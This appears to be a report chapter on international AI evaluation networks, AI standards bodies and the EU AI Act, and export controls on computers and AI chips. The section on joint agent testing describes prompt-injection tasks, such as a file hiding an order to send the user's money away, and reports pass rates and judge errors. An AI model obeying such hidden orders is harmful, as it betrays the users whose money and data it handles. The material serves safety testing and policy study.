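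Human graders also needed a common standard, because the same answer could be a failure in one country and harmless in another. Canada graded the Cantonese answers with Cantonese speakers in Canada in mind, and found that some prompts no longer described anything wrong. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. But the published scores come from a single Singaporean run in each language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about differences between languages and graders than between laboratories.

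### Testing agents

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. It covered AI agents, which are models that can plan and use tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to complete a task. According to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models. The United States did not take part.

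Singapore led a strand of the joint testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models acted as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved when one "sent" stolen funds. France and Kenya contributed tasks, including ten new ones from Kenya on phishing and other fraud, and the members took most of the rest from public tests.

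| Kind of task | Example | How the agent passes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Find a fake passport | Refuses | Does any part of it |
| **Harmless request, hidden attack** | Read a file that contains an order to send the user's money away | Ignores or refuses the hidden order | Obeys it even partly, or refuses the harmless request |
| **Harmless request, hidden risk** | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Leaves out the password or asks the user | Leaks it, refuses the request or cannot use the tools |

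Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. Model B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, passed between 14 and 35 per cent and averaged 23 per cent. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the models, tasks and risks were different.

A low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because a simulated tool did not work like the real one. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's evaluators found that hidden attacks worked less well in Farsi, and suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions. When a model complied with a harmful request, it often finished the task in English but only part of it in Farsi, and both outcomes counted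 as failures. The evaluators expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved, which a government relying on today's pass rate would miss.

Two other models judged the agents, and people in the participating institutes graded the same records. On average, one judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than the human graders, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

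France and South Korea also ran their own tests. France tried a new prompt that no longer asked the judge to identify the type of task it was grading, since the evaluators already knew. South Korea changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and found no significant effect on Model A's safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud, and South Korea could not tell whether the model or the judge was at fault.

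UK AISI led the second strand, on cybersecurity. British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two downloadable models, E and F, 79 hacking puzzles from a test called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. The evaluators started with the same settings, then each varied different ones. Their version of Cybench came from the American body CAISI, though no American team took part.

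Models E and F each had 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Model E used them all in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, often by repeating the same plan. Model F did so in only 19 per cent, because it usually stopped first. Doubling the allowance barely improved Model E's results, but its evaluators could have concluded that it needed more tokens if they had looked only at how often it ran out.

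### One model, several scores

The prompt is the part of a test that can most easily differ between laboratories. The evaluators ran Intercode with three prompts: a baseline, one that told the agent to reason in writing, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
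| **Baseline** | 67.5% | 56.5% | 11.0 points |
| **Written reasoning** | 62.0% | 55.6% | 6.4 points |
| **Step by step, with an example** | 62.8% | 50.8% | 12.0 points |

In ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles, Model E succeeded about 533 times out of 790 with the baseline prompt and about 490 times when told to reason in writing. Suppose one laboratory tests Model E and another tests Model F on the same puzzles, each with its own prompt. If the first uses the baseline and the second uses the worked example, Model E leads by 16.7 points. If the first asks for written reasoning and the second uses the baseline, Model E leads by only 5.5 points.

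Chance may explain part of this, since the prompt had no significant overall effect in the statistical model the evaluators fitted to all their cybersecurity runs.

Temperature had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39 per cent, while Model F, whose other settings already ruled out unlikely words, changed little. Seah and colleagues describe this correctly in their analysis but reverse the two models in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary.

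Some scores depended on faults in the test. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error ruined four of ten attempts. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A laboratory with a different network connection might have recorded a success.

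The same answers can receive different scores from different graders. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 72 of 156 tasks, or 46 per cent, and a judge model's verdicts differ from theirs on 36 tasks, or 23 per cent. If the judge is too lenient on all 36, the agent passes 108 tasks and its score rises to 69 per cent. If the judge is too lenient on 18 and too strict on 18, the score stays at 46 per cent, even though the judge makes just as many errors. Laboratories therefore need to know which way a judge errs as well as how often.

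### What an evaluator should write down

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight general points that the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should say in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and choose settings that suit the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, report each test separately, and write the main findings for non-specialists. They should also state their uncertainty and consider other languages and cultures. Ten governments could agree on these points partly because few scientists would object to any of them.

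The meeting left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- how much to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it

Singapore, Canada and France have since published papers on three of them. Singapore recommended test environments that resemble real use. Canada argued for sharing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. France suggested starting with small tests and asking which decision the results could change.

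The network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document is for evaluators outside the company that built the model being tested. It covers tests in which software, often another model, grades the answers, and much of its advice is about record-keeping.

| What to record | Why another laboratory needs it |
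|---|---|
| **Model version and the company running it** | Companies may run the same model with different limits on input length or with less precise arithmetic |
| **Prompts and settings, including those tried and dropped** | A score from the best of fifty prompts means something different from a score on the first |
| **Whether safeguards were on** | A refusal can hide an ability |
| **Number of attempts and how they were combined** | The same attempts can give different scores |
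| **Scoring rules and the judge's own records** | Others can check the judge against people |
| **Code version and full logs** | Others can look for faults and cheating |

If a model solves a puzzle in three out of ten attempts, the puzzle adds 0.3 to its score when the evaluator takes the average, 1 when a single success is enough, and 0 when most attempts must succeed. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not others, so the choice of scoring rule alone could change its score substantially.

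According to the network's document, evaluators comparing models should always grade answers in the same way but need not always use the same prompt. They should keep the prompt constant to find out which model does better with it, and look for the prompt that suits a model best to find out the most that model can do. The second approach favours models whose evaluators try harder, so the document advises choosing prompts on one set of questions (as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the total) and taking the final score from questions the evaluators have not looked at.

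These records would let a second laboratory repeat a test or find out why its own result differs. The records alone do not make two scores comparable, because a laboratory can fully document a test that used a poor prompt. The document also does not cover how to interpret results. It leaves out agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

The larger members have had the most influence on the common format. The document builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part. It repeatedly suggests running tests with Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, software that is free to download. The smaller members probably lose little by accepting the format, since few had a rival one.

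### Who runs the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya translated, graded and, in the third exercise, wrote new tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. The same is true of Canada, so national income cannot fully explain the division of work. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

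To check a result it doubts, a member needs access to the models and enough computing power to run them again. Kenya knows more than Singapore about mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili, a language in which the judge models were especially unreliable, but it would still need both to find out whether the scores on its own tasks were right. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise.

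All the members depend on the companies that build AI models. Anyone can test a downloadable model, which is one reason the exercises used so many of them, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets access and in what form. An institute usually needs the developer's consent to study a model before its release or examine its inner workings. None of the exercises obliged a developer to change a model or a government to act on the results. The network's guidance is also voluntary, and other bodies set formal standards.

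The United States presents its membership as a way to advance its own interests. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to support practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Most states join such bodies for their own benefit, and Britain also hopes the network will help its companies sell AI. But the American wording makes it harder for the network to admit China, or for China to adopt the network's methods without appearing to give in.

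UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members said in Seoul they would next work on practices for testing agents. Later that year, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents. The network has therefore gone more than a year without a new one, and its members have mostly produced guidance in that time.

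### Measurement before rules

The best argument for this slow work is that a limit on AI needs an agreed measure. Governments could count tonnes of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but they have no comparable unit for a rule that restricts any model able to solve 65 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles. Model E would break that rule with the baseline prompt and comply with either of the others, so each government could choose the prompt that suited its own companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible, so it relies on the kind of method the network is trying to establish.

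Shared measurement does not lead to shared limits on its own. The Vienna Convention on ozone research cut no emissions, and governments accepted the first cuts in Montreal before the science was settled. Governments that do not want limits can also keep calling for better tests indefinitely. The ozone case suggests that to agree on limits, governments need a measure good enough to write into a treaty, but not a finished science of evaluation.

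Test results would be harder to trust if a high score triggered a restriction. At present a laboratory gains nothing from making a model look weak. With restrictions at stake, a government might test its own companies' models with a poor prompt, too few attempts or a low token limit, and then accurately report the low score. Agreeing on a testing standard would no longer be enough, because each government would have a reason to evade it. Full logs would help to expose this, but only if the other side could see them and run the model itself, and the network has not yet secured that access even for all its own members.

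China's absence matters less for the network's testing methods than for any limit based on them. The best-practice document is public, and Chinese laboratories could follow it without joining, much as China adopted the civil signal design of GPS and Galileo for BeiDou. For a limit to work, China would have to accept the test results as well as the methods. That would require direct talks between testers on both sides, which the network does not provide.

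## AI standards in ISO, IEC and the European Union

American, Chinese and European experts already write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. It belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. SC 42's standards are voluntary and do not limit how capable a model may be. But a voluntary standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it, and the European Union is using this method with its own AI standards.

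### Who sits on the committee

ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), the subcommittee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts by September 2025. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

Each country has one vote, as in the early telegraph union, but its national standards body casts it. The US body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation, while China's is a government agency.

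ANSI also runs the committee's secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. The heads of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to a list of officers from the parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The Chinese-led group covers computing methods.

### From proposal to publication

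A standard passes through up to six stages, under rules that ISO/IEC (2026) publish jointly.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What the draft needs to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | A national body, for example, proposes a project | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of those in favour |
| **Preparation** | A working group writes a draft | Varies | Consensus in the group |
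| **Committee** | Members comment on the draft | 8 weeks or more | Consensus, in the chair's judgement |
| **Enquiry** | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| **Approval** | They vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same majorities |
| **Publication** | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

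Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of those concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the chair may proceed despite an objection after trying to resolve it. If the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry, it skips the approval vote.

In the two formal votes, the limit on votes against usually matters more than the two-thirds rule. If all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does, it takes 13 votes against to block a draft. Neither the United States nor China can block a draft alone, but European countries could do so together if enough of them took part.

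The rules also cover patents, which caused trouble over the signal that GPS and Galileo share. If a draft depends on a patented invention, the committee must ask the owner to promise to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that promise, the committee can include the invention only with permission from the governing boards of ISO and IEC.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

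SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a project plan a year later and published the standard in December 2023.

A company that follows the standard decides which of its AI work to include, puts someone in charge and assesses the risks, including those to people outside the company. It then chooses safeguards, checks whether they work and corrects any that do not. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might test each new version for bias against older applicants, record the results and name a manager who can stop a release.

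Independent auditors, not ISO, certify companies. The company pays the auditor, who reads its records, interviews staff and checks a sample of their work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for these auditors.

The certificate is evidence that a company has a working procedure for finding and fixing problems. This has some value, because a company without such a procedure may not notice that its model has become more dangerous. But the auditor does not have to attack the model or measure what it can do, and the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's model gave usable instructions for a weapon ten times as often as the other's. The certificate may also cover only one product or department.

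Rival states have been able to share this standard partly because it sets few requirements for the models themselves. China adopted it as a national standard in 2024, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes a similar adoption in Singapore, along with a programme to accredit auditors.

### How trade rules give standards force

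The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds the United States, China and the EU. It requires members to base mandatory product rules on relevant international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule that follows an international standard is also presumed, until shown otherwise, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

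In 2002, Peru won a WTO case against the EU by relying on a voluntary international food standard. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, but the standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualification, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's judges found that the EU should have used the standard as a basis for its rule, and the EU then changed the rule.

This obligation will often not apply to AI, because the agreement covers goods and many people use AI as an online service. A government may also depart from a standard for reasons of national security. And since December 2019 the WTO has had no working appeal court, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved.

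WTO members also disagree about which standards count as international. They have agreed on six principles for writing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. The United States thinks that any body that follows these principles, including an American engineering association, can produce an international standard. The EU gives more weight to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, where European countries have many votes.

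### The presumption of conformity

The EU ties standards more directly to its law. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. For example, it requires these systems to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. When they finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it is adequate, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

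The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the law then presumes that a system developed in accordance with such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. Most companies prefer the standard, so the people who write it largely decide what the law requires in practice.

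CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee wrote a separate standard on quality management, EN 18286, rather than adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because under ISO/IEC 42001 a company weighs risks against its own objectives, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people.

SC 42 still cooperates with JTC 21 through a group for joint work, and its business plan includes a joint vote on a document about AI in safety equipment. This cooperation lets Chinese and American experts influence European standards, though neither country votes in JTC 21. American companies can also send experts to JTC 21 through their European branches.

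### Why the European standards are late

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A Council of the EU timeline shows that the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, so the experts worked from an unfinished law for more than a year and then had nine months left. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably continue into 2026. The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026.

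Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who has edited several SC 42 documents, attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Act also contains requirements that no international project had covered. In a later article, Smith adds that the experts argued over working methods, participation and governance.

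In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a fast track that allows a standard to be published without a final vote if national members approve the draft at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, with members' comments held over until the next version. Smaller groups also took over some of the drafting. According to the law firm CMS, supporters thought the changes balanced urgency and transparency, while some of the drafters expected them to seriously harm standardisation. The critics have a point, because companies will build their systems to the first version and may have to change them when the second addresses the comments.

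CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a company organises its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. These requirements need further standards, which CEN and CENELEC expected to deliver late in 2026.

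By then the EU had postponed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The new dates below come from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
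|---|---|---|
| **Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and policing** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay shows a weakness in relying on voluntary standards to supply the details of a law. Anyone who wants the law to start later has a reason to prolong the drafting. Smith's ordinary explanations probably account for this delay, but the incentive will still exist when JTC 21 revises the standards.

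### The 1998 mutual recognition agreement

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. Each side kept its own product rules but agreed to let the other side's laboratories test exports against them.

| Sector | Result |
|---|---|
| **Telecommunications equipment** | Worked |
| **Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another)** | Worked |
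| **Recreational boats** | Came into operation |
| **Electrical safety** | Failed, because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself |
| **Medical devices** | Never came fully into operation |
| **Inspections of medicine factories** | Stalled, then worked under a new text from 2017 |

Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility were easier because the tests measure physical quantities that any competent laboratory can check, and regulators already relied on outside laboratories. With medicines, American officials had to rely on the judgement of foreign inspectors while remaining responsible for the safety of American patients. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed each EU state's inspectorate separately and accepted the last one in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement.

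For the purpose of recognising foreign tests, AI looks more like medicines than radios. Joint tests by the international network of evaluators have shown that government laboratories still get different scores from the same model, and a regulator who accepts a poor foreign test may have to answer for serious harm. The AI Act allows the EU to recognise testing bodies in other countries by agreement. But the United States and Europe, allies with similar laws, failed to make this kind of recognition work in two sectors out of six.

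### One product in five markets

Suppose a company has an AI system that reads X-rays and sells it in five countries. A test costs €200,000. Half pays for preparation, such as assembling the images, and half for running the test and writing the report. Registering the product costs another €20,000 in each country.

| | Testing | Registration | Total | Cost per unit if it sells 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
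| **Five laboratories, five standards** | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | €1,100,000 | €1,100 |
| **One recognised laboratory, five standards** | €600,000 | €100,000 | €700,000 | €700 |
| **One recognised laboratory, one standard** | €200,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 | €300 |

The middle row resembles the 1998 agreement. The company prepares once for €100,000, then pays €100,000 for each of five tests. Recognition alone saves €400,000, and a common standard saves another €400,000.

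The savings matter most to small companies. By moving from the first row to the last, a company would save €800 per unit if it sells 1,000 units, but only €8 if it sells 100,000. The savings also grow if the product changes often. A company that releases four versions a year and has to test and register each one would pay €4.4 million a year in the first row and €1.2 million in the last.

Separate tests in each market offer some protection. If five markets each use their own laboratory, each laboratory has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in only one case in 100,000. If the markets all recognise a single test, the fault will reach all five in one case in ten. The real difference is smaller because laboratories that use the same method tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, governments that recognise one another's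 tests would be wise to spend part of the savings on occasionally repeating them.

### Companies and governments in the room

Writing standards takes years of unpaid meetings, so most of the experts work for organisations that can afford to send them. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts in the committee.

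Companies reply that they know how the systems work and that outsiders would write rules nobody could follow. The standards bodies can also point to efforts to include others. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But a seat for ANEC does not balance dozens of company experts. The presumption of conformity makes following the text they write the normal way to comply with the law, so the Commission's review before publication in the Official Journal is an important check. That review is harder to do well when a law depends on a standard that is not yet available.

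American officials worry more about the Chinese government. China's standards body is part of the state, which called for a larger Chinese role in international standards in a 2021 national plan. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. State funding can pay for more experts and proposals than a purely commercial effort would, and officials can press companies to support a common position.

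These efforts have often failed when other countries objected. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. It suspended the requirement the next year under American pressure, and in 2006 the national members of ISO and IEC voted against adopting WAPI as an international standard. China has one of 49 votes in SC 42, while Americans hold the chair and the secretariat. Other governments also coordinate their standards work. Singapore's agencies, for example, present its proposals as national policy. The stronger concern is probably about subjects that interest few other countries, because a well-funded delegation can then write most of a draft before anyone opposes it.

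The meetings have continued despite the rivalry. SC 42's parent committee scheduled its November 2025 meeting for Chengdu, China, and Enterprise Singapore expected American and Chinese experts at the SC 42 meeting in Singapore in April 2026.

### Slow standards and fast models

Under the usual timetable, a draft that passes every stage on the first attempt spends at least 38 weeks in votes and consultations, not counting writing time. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless it gets an extension of up to a year. SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the standard came out a year after that release.

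ISO/IEC 42001 has remained useful because it covers a company's procedures, which change less than its models. A standard that named particular tests would have become outdated. Committees can also publish a technical specification, a less settled document that needs only one eight-week vote after drafting. This is faster, but SC 42's planning is still slow compared with frontier AI development. In the 2025 business plan, the working group on computing methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) among its plans for five or more years ahead.

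Singapore made the most direct attempt to close the gap in April 2026, when it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to test generative AI through benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Supporters can argue that without a common method each company will choose its own. Opponents can argue that the methods are too unreliable, and that companies would train their models to pass a fixed test and then advertise the result as proof of safety.

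Both sides are partly right, because a standard can specify a procedure without setting a pass mark. Experts know enough to specify which records a tester should keep, how to report uncertainty and how to describe an incident. They do not yet know what score on a test of hacking or biology would show that a frontier model is safe to release. The EU has not tried to settle this through JTC 21, whose standards are for high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a code of practice.

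Even with better tests, a pass mark would depend on how much risk a government will accept for a more capable model, and a standards committee has no authority to decide that for rival states.

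## Export controls on computers and AI chips, from CoCom to 2026

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. States use export controls to slow a rival without its consent, so any agreement is among the suppliers. During the Cold War, Western governments decided together which computers to keep from communist states through a committee called CoCom, in which each member had a veto. Since 2022 the United States has written most of the rules for AI chips itself and expected other states to follow them.

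### A committee with no treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They signed no treaty and kept their proceedings secret, which spared the French and Italian governments a debate in parliaments where communists held many seats. A decision took legal effect in a member country only when that country wrote it into its own rules, and each government issued its own licences.

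The members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear equipment, and industrial goods that armed forces could also use. Computers were on the industrial list, which caused most of the arguments. The members had to agree unanimously to add an item, remove one or allow a sale by exception. If a West German company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish university, its government had to ask the committee, and any other member could stop the sale. Sometimes the members allowed a sale with conditions. In the early 1970s they let Britain sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov after agreeing on safeguards against military use.

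The unanimity rule usually favoured the United States, which wanted longer lists than its allies did. It could not add an item alone, but it could block the removal of any item already listed. However, the committee could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. An American law of 1951 allowed the president to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. No president did so, since cutting off an ally would have weakened the alliance that the embargo served.

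### A limit measured in operations

A list of named computers would soon have gone out of date, so the members set performance limits. From 1991 they used a measure called composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). For a single processor, the formula was:

Mtops = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length/96)

Word length is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers. A computer that performed 15 million operations a second on 32-bit numbers scored 10 Mtops, below the 1991 limit of 12.5. At the same speed on 64-bit numbers it scored 15, so the seller needed a licence.

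A fixed limit on computing power covers more ordinary computers every year. If the limit is four times the power of a typical office computer, and computers double in power every two years, the typical office computer reaches the limit in four years. CoCom therefore had to keep raising its limits, and one reluctant member could delay each increase.

### When members broke ranks

During the Korean War the members adopted a stricter list for China, which restricted about 200 items that companies could still sell to the Soviet Union. Britain argued that this made little sense, because China could get the same goods through its Soviet ally. In May 1957, after talks with Washington failed, Britain announced that it would treat China like the Soviet Union. It did not ask for permission, so the American veto made no difference. Most of the other members soon did the same, while the United States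 kept a nearly complete ban on its own trade with China until 1971.

In 1982 the United States tried to control European sales directly, to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. In June President Ronald Reagan extended an American ban on pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

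In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines in the early 1980s that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine had misdescribed the machines to the Japanese licensing authorities, and CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it in late 1985.

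After the case became public in 1987, Japan prosecuted two managers, stopped Toshiba Machine's exports to communist countries for a year and strengthened its export law. The US Congress barred imports from the responsible companies for three years. The military damage is harder to establish because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the new machines came into use. Norwegian police also found that companies in other member states, including France, had made similar sales, which showed that CoCom's agreed controls had not ensured that each member checked what its own companies shipped.

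### What CoCom delayed, and what it cost

The Soviet Union and its allies copied Western computers several years late. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and the first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in 1972. The embargo explains some of this gap, since engineers had to reproduce machines they could not freely buy, without the manufacturer's help. But Soviet factories also had little reason to improve their products, and planners had chosen to copy a design that was already several years old. Any estimate of the embargo's share of the delay is a guess, because nobody can observe how the Soviet computer industry would have developed without CoCom.

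In 1987, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that American national security export controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion and about 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate covers all such controls, including those stricter than CoCom's, and does not subtract anything the West may have saved on defence. The panel wanted fewer controls and closer agreement with allies on those that remained, because a buyer refused by an American company could often go to a European or Japanese one.

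### Wassenaar, with Russia inside

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members. Russia joined at the start, while China has never been a member.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | US rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the list** | All members, unanimously | All members, by consensus | The United States |
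| **Who can stop another state's sale** | Any member | Nobody | The United States, if its law covers the goods |
| **Russia** | Target, as part of the Soviet Union | Member | Target |
| **China** | Target | Outside | Target |

Wassenaar's members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides alone which licences to grant. They tell one another about certain sales and refusals afterwards. The arrangement names no target country, which made Russian membership possible. Membership also gave Russia a veto over the lists, and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 other members found it much harder to add new technology.

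The United States and its partners began to coordinate export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where decisions require consensus and Russia can block them. In September 2024 the United States adopted controls on quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items that matched those of several partners, as Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) reports. Russia could not veto these controls because each government adopted them under its own law.

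### The first rules for AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The original limit applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test.

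Most of these chips never enter the United States before export, because Nvidia designs them in California and a Taiwanese company makes them. BIS therefore relies on its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these.

Chipmaking equipment was harder for the United States to control alone. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japan has several important equipment makers. The allies therefore faced the restraint game among themselves, because if American companies stopped selling while Dutch and Japanese ones continued, China would lose little and the American companies would lose their Chinese customers.

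The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment exports in January 2023 but published no text. Japan then required export licences for 23 kinds of equipment from July, and the Netherlands did so for certain lithography and other machines from September. Neither measure named China. Each government still made its own licensing decisions, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do.

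The delay helped Chinese buyers. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, though some of the increase came from ASML filling older orders. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries. Allies could therefore avoid American control by restricting their own companies.

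### Three tiers, and sales to China

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | The United States and 18 close allies | Few limits |
| **Two** | Most of the world | National limits equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies |
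| **Three** | China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Almost none |

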